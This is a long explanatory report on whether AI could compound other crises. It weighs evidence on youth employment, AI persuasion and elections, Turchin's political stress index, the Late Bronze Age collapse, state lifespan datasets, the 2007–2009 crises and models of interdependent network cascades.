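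American workers' share of business income fell from about 64% around 2000 to about 54% in late 2025, the lowest since official records began in 1947. Most of that fall came before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Economists blame older automation, foreign competition, weaker unions and the growth of a few very profitable companies. AI could prolong the decline.

### Are young workers losing out?

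The most detailed evidence on jobs comes from American payroll records. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) tracked between 3.5 and 5 million workers a month and ranked their occupations by how far language models could automate the tasks. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22–25 fell by about 11% in the most exposed 40% of occupations and grew by about 10% in the rest. Employment of this age group in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19% lower than if it had grown as much as in the others.

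Employers mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing those they had. Experienced workers had no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample rose by about 6%, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no sign of general job losses. They don't claim that AI caused the gap. The gap shrinks when they account for the education each occupation requires, it is larger in their sample than in national surveys, and some of the differences between occupations began before ChatGPT.

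Germany shows a similar pattern. Infobae's *Cómo puede afectar la inteligencia artificial a los empleos de entrada* (2026) reports an ifo Institute finding that full-time employment of people aged 20–24 in highly exposed occupations had fallen from about 279,000 to 239,000 since 2022, while total employment in the most exposed occupations grew by 1.8%. In France, job vacancies have grown more slowly in exposed occupations, but IT-Online's *AI and employment* (2026) reports that the slowdown affects experienced workers as much as beginners, which is hard to reconcile with the American age gap.

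Several other studies found little or no effect. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) found no jump in American graduates' unemployment in the summer of 2026. In Canada, the hiring rate for people aged 15–29 fell from 4% to 3.3% in jobs with low exposure to AI, but only from 3.2% to 3% in jobs that AI could more easily replace, according to HeadTopics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline*. Eurofound, a European Union agency, found that hiring had slowed after 2022 for young and middle-aged workers alike, Infobae reports.

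Remote work may explain part of the disagreement, because many jobs that AI can do are also jobs people do from home, where beginners are harder to train. *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (2026) notes that in some settings the apparent effect of AI is much weaker once researchers account for remote work. However, the gap in the American payroll data remained after a similar check.

These findings conflict less than they seem to. Young people who can't get a job exposed to AI may take another one or stay in education, so hiring can fall in some professions without a rise in unemployment. AI had probably not caused mass unemployment by mid-2026. Beginners in some professions do seem to be having a harder time, but nobody has established how much of this AI has caused.

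### Turchin's index of political stress

A shortage of jobs for graduates may seem a small threat to a state, but one theory of revolution treats it as a serious danger. Peter Turchin, who uses mathematical models to study history, developed structural-demographic theory from the sociologist Jack Goldstone's work on revolutions. The theory combines three pressures:

- **Popular distress.** Wages lag behind the growth of the economy. The pressure is greater when many people are in their twenties and live in cities, where they can organise.
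- **Competition among elites.** More people have the wealth or education to expect powerful positions than there are positions to fill. Some of those who miss out turn against the system and lead discontented workers.
- **State fiscal weakness.** The government has large debts and people distrust it, so it struggles to pay for soldiers, officials or concessions.

Turchin multiplies them:

political stress = popular distress × elite competition × fiscal weakness.

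The index multiplies three pressures together. If each starts at 1 and one rises by 50%, the index rises to 1.5. If all three rise by 50%, it reaches about 3.4 (1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5), whereas an average of the three would be only 1.5. The pressures compound, since a rise in one increases the index more when the others are high.

Because the index multiplies its components, a fall in one can also offset rises in the others. If AI raised popular distress and elite competition by 20% each, but extra tax revenue cut fiscal weakness by 30%, the index would hardly change, since 1.2 × 1.2 × 0.7 is about 1.01.

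This compounding is an assumption of the formula, so the formula doesn't prove it. To test it, researchers would have to compare enough societies where one pressure rose alone with enough where several rose together. Their results might also depend on how they chose to measure each pressure. Turchin, for example, has used the number of lawyers relative to the population as one sign of elite competition.

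The theory's best-known success is Turchin's 2010 forecast in the journal *Nature* that political instability in the United States and Western Europe was likely to grow over the next decade. He expected an American peak around 2020. Huge protests and some riots took place that year, and a crowd stormed the US Capitol in January 2021. Turchin and Andrey Korotayev reported in 2020 that demonstrations and riots had increased over the decade.

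Critics reply that Turchin never specified how much unrest would confirm his forecast. The unrest of 2020 also followed a pandemic and a police killing, neither of which his theory could predict. Turchin can fairly answer that these were triggers and that his theory concerns the underlying stress. Still, one fairly accurate forecast is not much evidence for a general theory of history. The forecast also relied partly on weaker evidence, a 50-year cycle of American political violence with peaks around 1870, 1920 and 1970 but none around 1820, when the cycle would also predict one.

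Unrest also doesn't always destroy a government's ability to act. During the unrest of 2020, the American government sent money to most households and paid for vaccines that were ready within a year. AI would have to cause more severe or longer unrest than that to support Bales's first mechanism.

### Can repeated emergencies exhaust institutions?

Covid-19 shows how long a crisis can leave public services overstretched. The waiting list for planned hospital treatment in England grew from about 4.6 million cases in February 2020 to almost 7.8 million in September 2023. A second pandemic in 2023 would have reached a health service still dealing with the first.

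Bales also mentions disaster fatigue, in which one disaster after another leaves people too discouraged to respond. Anna Petherick and colleagues looked for something similar in surveys from 14 countries during 2020. As the year went on, people kept less distance from others but wore masks more, apparently because they tired of distancing, which took more effort, and got used to masks.

Repeated disasters can also make a society better prepared. A cyclone killed at least 300,000 people in what is now Bangladesh in 1970, and another killed about 140,000 in 1991. Cyclone Sidr, a storm of similar strength, killed fewer than 5,000 in 2007, because the country had built shelters and trained volunteers to spread warnings. But Bangladesh had years between its worst storms, and foreign aid to help it rebuild. Exhaustion is more likely if emergencies come faster than institutions can recover.

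People using AI have already overwhelmed at least one small institution. A small group of developers maintains curl, a free program for transferring data that billions of devices use. In January 2026 its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, announced that the project would stop paying people for reporting security flaws, because the team was receiving so many worthless reports written with AI. Yet he had also praised researchers whose AI tools found dozens of real faults in curl. Nobody has shown that AI is overwhelming a health service or an emergency agency in the same way.

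### Do protected elites fail to act?

London in the 1850s is a good example of Bales's third mechanism. Cholera killed about 10,000 Londoners in 1853–1854, mostly in poorer districts, but Parliament did not pay for a proper sewer system. In the hot summer of 1858, the stench of sewage in the Thames reached Parliament, which within weeks passed a law to fund the sewers.

Seeing other people's hardship doesn't necessarily have the same effect. In an experiment in wealthy American neighbourhoods, the political scientist Melissa Sands had people ask passers-by to sign a petition for a tax on millionaires. Passers-by were less likely to sign when an actor who looked poor was standing nearby. The members of Parliament may have responded differently in 1858 because they were suffering from the smell themselves.

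Many possible harms from AI would affect the rich too. Private hospitals depend on the same power grid as public ones, and rich households own most of the shares that would lose value in a crash. But elites are better protected from job losses and failing public services, so if Bales is right about insulation, they would probably neglect those harms first. Nobody has tested insulation for AI, so it is the least supported of his four mechanisms.

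### How persuasive is AI?

Bales's fourth mechanism, degraded public knowledge, is easier to test because researchers can randomly assign people to talk to a chatbot. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) is the largest comparison of AI with skilled human persuaders. In its main experiments, people in Britain rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with an AI or a human persuader for a median of 14 minutes, then rated it again. A control group chatted about a neutral topic.

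The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They shifted people's views by 8.3 points, compared with about 13 points for AI and 4.7 for ordinary members of the public.

The AI's main advantage seems to have been how much it could write. It wrote an average of 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to short messages at human speed, it did no better than debaters with extra coaching. The number of factual claims in a conversation strongly predicted how persuasive it was. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, and people could barely tell which persuaders had misled them.

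When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, AI's persuasive effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. This is reassuring about elections, which come after months of competing messages, but less so about emergencies, because a false claim that a flood warning is a hoax can do harm even if people believe it for only a few hours.

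AI can also get people to act. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 British adults, in which chatbots encouraged people to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. The conversations, which lasted about seven minutes on average, raised the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

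The chatbots that changed people's opinions most were not the ones that got the most people to sign the petition. Opinions changed mainly among people who had not supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already did. AI propaganda might therefore do more to mobilise angry people than to convert their opponents. But the researchers paid people to take part, and signing a petition is a much smaller step than joining a riot or refusing to evacuate.

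### Why elections have changed less than many people feared

American campaigns and their supporters used AI heavily in the 2026 midterm elections. According to The Standard's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of US midterm elections?* (2026), the Wesleyan Media Project had counted 220 AI-generated advertisements worth over $137 million by early October, compared with $50,000 in the 2024 cycle. After the election, the project put the total at $187 million or more.

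Over 90% of that money supported Republicans, many of whom lost. Strategists interviewed for KPBS's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (2026) thought the advertisements had made little difference. This is only their opinion, and some of those candidates might have lost by more without the advertisements. But it fits an earlier analysis of 49 field experiments, in which Joshua Kalla and David Broockman concluded that campaign contact and advertising have, on average, almost no effect on whom Americans vote for in general elections.

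Conversations with chatbots may persuade voters more than advertisements do. Hause Lin and colleagues found that a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris in 2024 moved likely Trump voters about 4 points towards her on a 100-point scale. Similar chatbots moved opposing voters by about 10 points in Canada and Poland, perhaps because fewer voters there had firm opinions about the candidates. A campaign would still have to get millions of people to talk to its chatbot without paying them.

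*Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (2026) cites research suggesting that deepfakes, realistic fake recordings or images, are more likely to reduce trust in elections and the media than to change how people see a candidate. KPBS reports that about 61% of Americans were concerned that deepfakes had affected the midterms. Suspicion of manipulation can disrupt an election by itself. Romania's constitutional court annulled a presidential election in December 2024 after intelligence agencies described a coordinated TikTok campaign, though AI was not central to the case.

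Distrust can lead to more deaths in a crisis. Jacob Wallace and colleagues found that in Florida and Ohio, once every adult could get a COVID-19 vaccine, the excess death rate was 43% higher among Republican voters than among Democratic voters. A comparison of 177 countries found fewer infections where people trusted their government and each other more, though these countries differ in many other ways. No study has shown that AI has lowered trust by a similar amount, but if it did so before the next pandemic, the two harms would probably compound.

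Chatbots can also correct false beliefs. Thomas Costello and colleagues found that people who held a conspiracy theory believed it about 20% less after a short conversation with GPT-4, and the effect lasted at least two months. In tests described in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026), chatbots consistently rejected election conspiracies, but most failed to recognise AI-generated images, audio or video, including some they had made themselves. Chatbots may therefore be more useful for checking familiar rumours than new videos.

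### Can AI make governments more capable?

Bales mentions only in a footnote that AI could strengthen government institutions, but AI has already improved flood forecasts, helped Togo make cash payments and helped governments collect tax. In nine French departments, tax officials used AI to find over 20,000 undeclared swimming pools in aerial photographs, which brought in about €10 million.

Savings in ordinary office work are less certain. In a trial with 20,000 British civil servants, participants reported that an AI assistant saved them 26 minutes a day. A separate evaluation at the Department for Business and Trade found no good evidence that the time saved had made staff more productive. Even if the savings are real, they add to a country's capacity in a crisis only if the government keeps the spare staff or moves them to useful work.

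Governments can also damage trust by using AI badly. The Dutch tax authority used a self-learning system to choose which childcare benefit claims to investigate, and officials wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021. Harsh rules did much of the harm, but the software helped officials apply them to more families.

Faster growth could bring in more tax, but revenue may grow more slowly than income if a larger share of income goes to owners and is taxed at a lower rate. In the earlier example of an economy with an income of 100, workers receive 60 and owners 40. If the government taxes pay at 30% and owners' income at 15%, it collects 18 from workers and 6 from owners, a total of 24. If AI raises income to 110 and cuts labour's share to 50%, the government collects 24.75. Its revenue has risen by 0.75, but workers' pay has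 fallen by 5. To make up that loss, the government would have to tax owners more, and they might use their growing wealth to resist.

Greater state capacity also does not always benefit the public, because a government that can find flood victims by satellite can use similar tools to find protesters.

### How to tell which effect is stronger

Researchers could compare how similar places cope with similar emergencies before and after they adopt AI. A simple version of the test is

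harm = a + b × shock + c × AI use + d × (shock × AI use).

Here b is the harm from a shock without AI, and c is the effect of AI in normal times. The important number is d, which is positive if AI makes shocks more harmful and negative if it helps people cope. Harm could be deaths above the normal level or the number of days families wait for aid.

Well-run governments may adopt AI first, which would make it look more helpful than it is. Researchers could reduce this problem by comparing each place with its own earlier record, especially where a national programme introduced the same software in different regions at different times. They would also have to measure officials' use of AI separately from the spread of AI-generated falsehoods, because the two could have opposite effects. In a flood, for example, officials' use of AI might speed up aid while AI-generated falsehoods led fewer people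 to evacuate.

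## Have combined crises brought societies down before?

Many past societies faced war, hunger and disease at once. A few collapsed, while others survived in a changed form. Their history is useful evidence on whether crises compound, and on whether a weakened society can fall to a shock it would once have survived. It is much weaker evidence about AI, and researchers have not yet tested how AI would combine with other crises.

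### The end of the Late Bronze Age

In the thirteenth century BC, several wealthy states traded with one another around the eastern Mediterranean. The Hittites ruled most of what is now Turkey, pharaohs ruled Egypt, and Greek kings governed from fortified palaces. All of them needed bronze, which smiths made from copper and tin, and tin came from far away. A ship that sank off southern Turkey around 1300 BC was carrying about ten tonnes of copper and one of tin, roughly the ratio needed to make bronze.

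Within a few decades of 1200 BC the Hittite empire had disappeared, the Greek palaces had burned, and attackers had destroyed the Syrian port of Ugarit. Greeks stopped writing for about four centuries. Egypt survived but lost its lands in Canaan. Archaeologists broadly agree on this outline but disagree about the causes.

The best-dated evidence concerns drought. For *Severe multi-year drought coincident with Hittite collapse around 1198–1196 bc* (2023), Manning, Kocik and colleagues measured the rings of ancient juniper logs from a site about 230 kilometres west of Hattusa, the Hittite capital. Junipers grow narrower rings in dry years. The years 1198, 1197 and 1196 BC, give or take three years, all fell within the driest 6.25% of the record. They chose that cut-off because 6.25% of recent years at a nearby weather station had less than 250 millimetres of rain, about the minimum for growing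 cereals.

Farmers in the region usually stored enough grain for one bad year, not three. If dry years came at random, three years this dry would occur in a row only about once in 4,000 years, yet tree rings show three such runs in 701 years. Droughts therefore seem to cluster, though trees may take more than a year to recover from a drought, which would make the clustering look stronger than it was.

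In Cyprus Mail's *Tree study shows how drought may have doomed ancient Hittite empire* (2023), Brita Lorentzen, one of the researchers, says that without a harvest, it is likely that the government lost its taxes, soldiers deserted and people left in search of food. Hattusa was far from any port, and pack animals could not bring in enough grain to feed it. Judging by surviving letters, neighbours such as Ugarit, which had troubles of their own, may have held back grain. Ugarit's last king also wrote that enemy ships were burning his towns while his troops were in Hittite territory and his fleet was away. If he had sent them to help the Hittites, the Hittite crisis left Ugarit undefended.

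Several other parts of the story are disputed:

- **Invasion.** Historians used to blame the "Sea Peoples", raiders whom the pharaoh Ramesses III claimed to have defeated in 1188 or 1177 BC. But excavations suggest that the royal court left Hattusa before the city burned. Some of the raiders may themselves have been fleeing hunger.
- **Revolt.** The last known Hittite king fought rivals inside his own region, but there is little direct evidence of popular uprisings. At Hazor, in modern Israel, one of the excavation's directors blamed the city's destruction on its own residents and the other blamed Israelite invaders.
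- **Climate.** *Earliest millet cultivation reflects steppe connections, dietary flexibility, and resilience* lists drought in Greece alongside migration, unstable trade and earthquakes, and notes that the climate changed differently from region to region.

The tree rings also allow a rough test of whether crises compound. They show three similarly dry years around 1494–1492 BC, which the Hittite kingdom survived. At other times it survived plague, invasions and fights over the throne. Around 1200 BC it faced drought, war and internal rivalry together and fell, as one would expect if the crises compounded. But fewer trees cover the earlier drought, and the kingdom may have changed in other ways in the three centuries between. Manning and colleagues conclude that drought contributed to the collapse but was not its only cause, and concede that they lack the evidence to establish direct causation.

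*Environmental Roots of the Late Bronze Age Crisis* finds signs of drought on Cyprus too, but new centres of population and power grew up on the island afterwards. In the Hittites' former lands, smaller kingdoms preserved some of the old culture. Manning and colleagues write that total collapses are rare in history, and that much of ordinary life usually continues when an empire ends.

### How long do states last?

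One well-documented case can't show how often societies collapse, so researchers have built databases. Luke Kemp, who led the work on *Climate Endgame*, assembled one of the largest. *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset* (Kemp, 2024) lists start and end dates for more than 440 states between 3100 BC and 2021.

An "end" in this list may be the failure of a whole society's institutions or just a coup. Rome's change from a republic to an empire counts as an end. CSER, the Cambridge research centre where Kemp worked on the data, describes a stricter version in which a state ends only when it loses its independence for more than 25 years. Even that version would include a conquest that made little difference to most people. Kemp also left out 30 societies because their dates were too uncertain or they might not have been states. These include some of the most famous examples of collapse, such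 as the Maya, the Indus Valley civilisation and Rapa Nui (Easter Island). The data are therefore better evidence of how long governments last than of how often societies collapse.

*The vulnerability of aging states* (Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues, 2023) used these data to test whether states become more fragile with age. It found that a state's risk of ending rose steeply for about two centuries after its formation and then levelled off. The results were similar for 324 states from MOROS and 291 from Seshat, a separate historical database, according to *States have a shelf life of about 200 years* (Curry, 2024). An earlier study of 42 empires had found that age made no difference.

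Curry's title is misleading because a shelf life implies that states expire at a certain age, whereas their risk of ending levels off. If, for illustration, every state at least 200 years old had a 0.5% chance of ending each year, a state aged 200 and one aged 600 would both have about a 61% chance of lasting another century. The finding also doesn't explain why young states are safer. Scheffer and colleagues suggest environmental damage, growing complexity, inequality and governments that exploit their people as possible mechanisms, not as results.

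Some separate evidence suggests that societies lose resilience. The Pueblo people of what is now the south-western United States went through crises around AD 700, 890, 1145 and 1285, in which population and maize farming shrank and violence increased. Curry reports that each recovery was slower than the one before. Slower recovery is a common warning sign that a system is approaching a tipping point, though four crises in one region are a small sample.

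### What Seshat's crises have in common

Seshat researchers, including Turchin, have also collected data on 168 historical crises, whether or not the state survived. Hoyer, Francois and colleagues (2026) report in *Flattening the curve on societal crisis* that the vast majority led to heavy loss of life, failed institutions, civil war or collapse. According to *What factors allow societies to survive a crisis?*, a forum summary of the research, the crises lasted a median of 22 years and about half involved civil war.

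These figures probably make crises look more destructive than they usually are. The researchers started with crises that historians had suggested, and historians are more likely to write about a civil war than about a bad decade that ended quietly. The measure of severity is also crude. It counts how many of 15 possible outcomes occurred, so a crisis with several modest political upheavals can score higher than one with a single enormous loss of life.

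*All crises are unhappy in their own way*, which describes the database, reports that the outcomes were largely unpredictable and uncorrelated with one another. If civil wars regularly caused epidemics, for example, the two should appear together more often than by chance. The lack of correlation is therefore evidence against crises usually setting one another off. It doesn't rule out compounding, which can happen even when neither crisis causes the other. Testing for that would require death tolls, but the database mostly records whether an outcome occurred.

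Hoyer, Bennett and colleagues (2023), in *Navigating polycrisis*, argue that the effect of a drought or flood depends on a society's existing culture, politics and economy. The 2026 study's example is fourteenth-century Egypt, where floods ruined food supplies and plague killed much of the population. The ruling Mamluks, a military elite, spent heavily on monuments instead of relief. Civil war followed, and rivals killed the sultan. The study says the empire collapsed soon afterwards, but Mamluk sultans ruled Egypt until the Ottomans conquered it in 1517, about 170 years after the plague arrived, so Egypt is a better example of crises leading to political violence than of crises destroying a state.

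The researchers mostly blame what they call the "wealth pump", in which elites use their power to gain more wealth and that wealth to gain more power. This process drives the popular distress and elite competition in Turchin's index. The researchers also examined four societies that avoided the worst outcomes, including nineteenth-century England and the early twentieth-century United States. In their account, these societies reduced inequality, built stronger governments and had elites who accepted reform.

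England is a questionable example of reduced inequality. Its rulers gave more men the vote and protected some workers, but the richest tenth still owned about 90% of private wealth just before the First World War. Looking only at successes can also make reform seem more reliable than it is. French ministers repeatedly tried to reform taxes in the 1780s, but a revolution still followed. A fairer test would include every government that attempted reform under similar pressure.

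### Kemp's "Goliath's Curse"

Kemp's book *Goliath's Curse* (2025) draws on both databases and reaches a similar conclusion about inequality. Kemp calls a society a "Goliath" if a few people dominate the rest by force and by controlling resources. According to The Irish Times's summary of his argument, prosperity leads elites to compete for status and take over the state. When a trigger such as drought, disease or invasion arrives, citizens under the stress of inequality no longer trust one another enough to resist it.

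The findings of Kemp and the Seshat researchers aren't fully independent, because MOROS draws partly on Seshat. Regular measurements of inequality also don't exist for most of these states. Curry cites an estimate that the late western Roman Empire was three-quarters of the way to the greatest inequality possible. That fits Kemp's theory, but Rome had been very unequal for centuries before it fell, so inequality alone can't explain the timing.

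Peace Magazine's review, *Goliath’s Curse* (2026), notes that, as Kemp himself recognises, 99.99% of the people who lived in these millennia are absent from the historical record. *The people’s history of collapse* points out that surviving documents mostly come from rulers and other literate people, who had the most to lose. Descriptions of a "dark age" may therefore exaggerate how bad it was for everyone else.

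Kemp points to this bias in arguing that collapse was often good for ordinary people. The Tyee (2025) reports that he defines societal collapse as the sudden loss of hierarchical government, large amounts of energy and dense urban populations. Those losses would not necessarily harm a farmer who had paid heavy taxes. One of his examples of a collapse that helped ordinary people is the eastern Mediterranean after 1200 BC. Skeletons also suggest that people in parts of Europe grew taller after the western Roman Empire fell.

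But skeletons and living standards are mainly evidence about the survivors, and a comparison of harm has to include the people who died. By some estimates, Greece lost at least half its population after the palaces burned, through death, migration or fewer births. Those who remained had more land each, so they could eat better even if the collapse itself had been terrible.

Noema's *Humanity's Endgame* reports that Kemp fears modern society is headed for disaster, and he does not expect its collapse to be a liberation. In interviews about his book, he has said a collapse would be worse today because rulers fighting to keep power have nuclear weapons, most people no longer know how to grow their own food, and threats such as climate change are larger than those of the past.

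He sees AI as another product of concentrated power. In his chapter on MOROS, he writes that a small number of powerful countries and the companies they support create most global risks, and in interviews he has included AI among these risks, along with nuclear weapons and fossil fuels. A hostile column in Scoop quotes his complaint that people find it easier to imagine building "intelligence on silicon" than making democracy work on a large scale or escaping arms races. His historical data can't test this political argument about who controls AI, because they record when states began and ended, not which technologies they used.

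### How oil, food and credit failed together in 2007–2009

The crisis of 2007–2009 is a closer guide to the modern economy. In *Synchronous failure*, Homer-Dixon, Walker and colleagues (2015) argue that the oil, food and financial crises of those years did not coincide by chance. They use "synchronous failure" to mean crises that strike several systems at about the same time because slow stresses have weakened them all and links between them make them reach their breaking points together.

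In their model, a system fails when

stress ÷ coping capacity > 1.

Two changes that are harmless separately can cause a crisis together. Suppose a system faces a stress of 80 and can cope with 100. If stress rises by 15%, to 92, the system can still cope. It can also cope if its capacity falls by 15% instead, to 85. But if both happen, the stress of 92 exceeds the capacity of 85.

The links began with cheap loans and looser regulation, which from the 1980s helped the world economy grow quickly, especially in Asia. This growth increased demand for oil, but supply could not keep up because older fields were declining and new oil was harder to extract. The price of light crude rose from $90 a barrel in January 2008 to nearly $150 by the middle of the year.

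Average food prices nearly doubled between 2006 and mid-2008. Expensive oil meant that farmers paid more for fuel and fertiliser, and some used their land to grow crops for biofuel. Grain reserves were already low, and a long drought had reduced Australia's harvests. Then Brazil, India, Vietnam and other producers banned some food exports. People rioted in dozens of poor countries, and in Haiti the senate dismissed the prime minister after a week of riots.

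Homer-Dixon and colleagues also suggest that oil helped trigger the financial crash. American lenders had sold many risky mortgages in distant suburbs, where residents often drove for hours each day. After petrol passed $4 a gallon in June 2008, more of these households defaulted, which reduced the value of securities based on their mortgages. After Lehman Brothers failed in September, banks became afraid to deal with one another because nobody knew who held the losses.

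Rising oil prices could have made the mortgage crisis worse, but they probably didn't start it. In several cities, house prices fell further in areas with long commutes. But American house prices had peaked in 2006, large mortgage lenders were failing in 2007, and the investment bank Bear Stearns needed a rescue in March 2008, three months before petrol reached $4 a gallon. Homer-Dixon and colleagues acknowledge that researchers disagree about what triggered the crisis.

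### Why the world economy did not collapse

The economists Barry Eichengreen and Kevin O'Rourke found that world industrial output fell about as fast in the first year of the 2008 financial crisis as it had after 1929, and that trade fell faster. In the 1930s governments raised tariffs and let thousands of banks fail, and industrial output went on falling for about three years. In 2008 and 2009 governments instead rescued banks, spent more and mostly kept trade open. The US Federal Reserve cut interest rates almost to zero and lent foreign central banks nearly $600 billion to pass on to their own banks. World output fell by only a little over 1% in 2009.

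Some of the crises also weakened one another. The crash reduced demand for oil, and by the end of 2008 a barrel cost less than $50. WRI's *Complex Disasters in a Globalized World* attributes the fall in food prices in 2009 to a larger grain harvest and to lower demand after the crash. Homer-Dixon and colleagues report that major wheat and maize exporters increased production by 25–30% in the year after prices peaked. Cheaper food was less help to people who had lost their jobs, but it made further riots less likely.

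The recovery was incomplete. Food prices rose above their 2008 peak by the end of 2010, as the Arab uprisings began. Homer-Dixon and colleagues argue that "second chances" are becoming rarer, because a crisis is now more likely to reach the countries that would once have helped.

The Soviet Union's collapse was severe but limited. Russia's output fell by about 40% in the 1990s, and men's life expectancy dropped by roughly six years between 1990 and 1994. But foreign governments lent Russia money and helped it secure its nuclear weapons, and its output recovered in the following decade. Even the global financial crisis left some economies growing, which weakens the argument that a worldwide crisis would give societies no second chance. China's economy grew by about 9% in 2009, partly because of a huge spending programme, and its demand helped other exporters recover.

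### What carries over to the present

Modern societies have many advantages over the Hittites. They can forecast droughts, breed hardier crops, move grain across oceans and find substitutes for scarce resources. In 2015 Homer-Dixon and colleagues expected oil to become steadily harder to obtain, but American production more than doubled between 2008 and 2023 as companies extracted oil from shale. The researchers had answered the objection that crises encourage innovation by saying that humanity is in a race between its problems and its ability to solve them. So far, innovation has done more to relieve oil scarcity than to limit climate change.

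Wealth has still not removed the old weaknesses. The world's cereal reserves amount to about 30% of yearly consumption, while Hittite farmers aimed to store enough to survive the loss of a whole harvest. Reserves can be smaller today because a drought rarely affects every major producer, but importers depend on those producers continuing to sell. A much smaller share of people can now feed themselves. Most people in the Bronze Age farmed, compared with about a quarter of the world's workers today and under 5% in many rich countries.

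The University of Exeter quotes Marten Scheffer, who led the study of ageing states, as saying that modern societies can't expect to be immune to the mechanisms that weakened earlier ones. That is a reasonable warning about unfairness, scarcity and distrust. His finding that risk rises for two centuries is harder to apply to a modern democracy, because his data end in 1800 and include many states where one lost battle or murdered king could end a dynasty.

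Past recoveries are only partly reassuring. Survivors eventually rebuilt after every large regional collapse, but none of those collapses was global. China's Shang dynasty, for example, was flourishing when the Hittite empire fell. No earlier collapse involved nuclear weapons, which could darken the sky even over countries that took no part in a war. The historical record also could not include a permanent global collapse, because if one had happened, there would be no modern historians to study it.

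AI has no close historical precedent. Printing is perhaps the nearest comparison, since it spread both religious propaganda before Europe's wars of religion and the scientific work that later made Europe richer. Unlike a printing press, however, AI could also run a power grid, advise a general or break into a bank's computer systems. History gives moderate support to the claim that unequal, distrustful societies cope badly when several shocks arrive together. Judging whether AI makes societies more unequal and distrustful requires present-day evidence.

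## How are cascades between systems modelled?

Models let researchers change one condition at a time. They cannot do this with real events, such as by rerunning the 2008 financial crisis with cheaper oil to see whether the same banks would have failed. The results are informative only if the model resembles the real world. Network models trace how failures spread along connections. Tipping-point equations describe systems that shift abruptly from one state to another. System dynamics models track quantities such as population and pollution, and agent-based models simulate many separate decision-makers. When researchers cannot write reliable equations, they use maps, scores, probabilities and stories based on expert judgement.

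### Networks that depend on each other

Power stations need computers to control them, and the computers need electricity. Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues (2009), in *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks*, modelled this as two networks, one of stations and one of computers. They paired each station with one computer and linked the members of each network at random. A station or computer works only if its partner works and it still belongs to the largest connected group in its own network.

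The cascade follows a simple rule:

1. Some power stations fail at random, and their computers fail with them.
2. The power network breaks into pieces. Every station outside the largest piece stops working, and so does its computer.
3. The loss of those computers breaks up the computer network. Every computer outside its largest piece stops working, and so does its power station.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until no more nodes fail.

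The inputs are the average number of links per node, k, and the share of nodes that survive the initial failure, p. The output is W, the share still working at the end. In a random network, a node has a probability of e^(−kW) of having no link to a working node. If S is the probability that it has at least one, then

S = 1 − e^(−kW).

In a single network, a node keeps working if it survives the initial failure, with probability p, and then stays connected, with probability S, so the fraction of nodes still working is W = pS. In two interdependent networks, the node's partner in the other network must also stay connected, so W = pS².

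The extra condition makes the networks much easier to fragment. A single network keeps a large working group only if p × k is greater than 1. With four links per node, p must be above 0.25, so the network fragments after about 75% of its nodes fail. For two fully interdependent networks, Buldyrev and colleagues calculated that p × k must be greater than 2.4554. With four links per node, p must then be above 0.614, so both networks fragment after about 39% of the nodes in one of them fail.

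*Cascading Failures in Complex Networks* (2020) explains that a single network declines gradually, while interdependent networks collapse abruptly. With four links per node, an initial loss of 35% leaves about 46% of the interdependent nodes working, but a loss of 40% leaves essentially none. A single network that lost 40% would still have about 53% working. An operator who saw the interdependent system survive a 35% loss might wrongly conclude that it could survive 40%.

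Buldyrev and colleagues also found that interdependent networks with a few very well-connected hubs are more fragile than those with the same average number of links spread evenly. In a single network, hubs improve resistance to random failures. Interdependence reverses this effect because a hub may depend on a node in the other network that has few links, and when that node loses them the hub fails too.

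The figures of 75% and 39% are not thresholds for any real power grid. The model has no backup power, and nodes cut off from the largest group fail immediately. During the Iberian blackout, by contrast, phone masts ran on batteries and engineers restarted the Spanish grid as eight separate islands. The model also leaves out capacity, but a real power station can fail from overload even when all its connections are intact.

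*Catastrophic Cascade of Failures in Interdependent Networks* (2010), a follow-up with the same title, includes partial dependence, which is more realistic. Roni Parshani, Sergey Buldyrev and Shlomo Havlin found that if few enough nodes depend on the other network, the collapse becomes gradual again. A power company that adopts AI but can still run its grid by hand is only partly dependent on its software, and it loses that protection if it gets rid of the staff who know how to do so.

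### Tipping points that push one another

A network node either works or fails, but many systems weaken before they change. The simplest equation for this is

dx/dt = x − x³ + c.

Here x is the state of the system, dx/dt is how fast that state changes, and c is the pressure on it. When c is zero, the system can rest at x = −1, its normal state, or x = +1, its tipped state. The point between them, x = 0, is unstable, so a small disturbance there moves the system towards one state or the other. As c rises, the normal resting point and the unstable point move towards each other. They meet and disappear when c reaches √(4/27), or about 0.385, and the system then moves to the tipped state. Reducing c to 0.3 would not bring it back, because the tipped state remains stable until c falls below −0.385.

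Researchers model two connected systems by letting the state of one change the pressure on the other. In an invented example, the pressure is 0.35 on system 1 and 0.22 on system 2. System 1 adds a further 0.07 × (x₁ + 1) to the pressure on system 2, where x₁ is the state of system 1. While system 1 is in its normal state, x₁ is about −0.71, so the added pressure is only 0.02. If the pressure on system 1 rises to 0.40 and it tips, x₁ rises to about 1.16 and the added pressure rises to 0.15.

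| Added stress | Pressure on system 1 | Pressure on system 2, including the link | Result |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| None | 0.35 | 0.240 | Neither tips |
| 0.05 on both | 0.40 | 0.421 | Both tip |
| 0.05 on system 1 only | 0.40 | 0.371 | Only system 1 tips |
| 0.05 on system 2 only | 0.35 | 0.290 | Neither tips |

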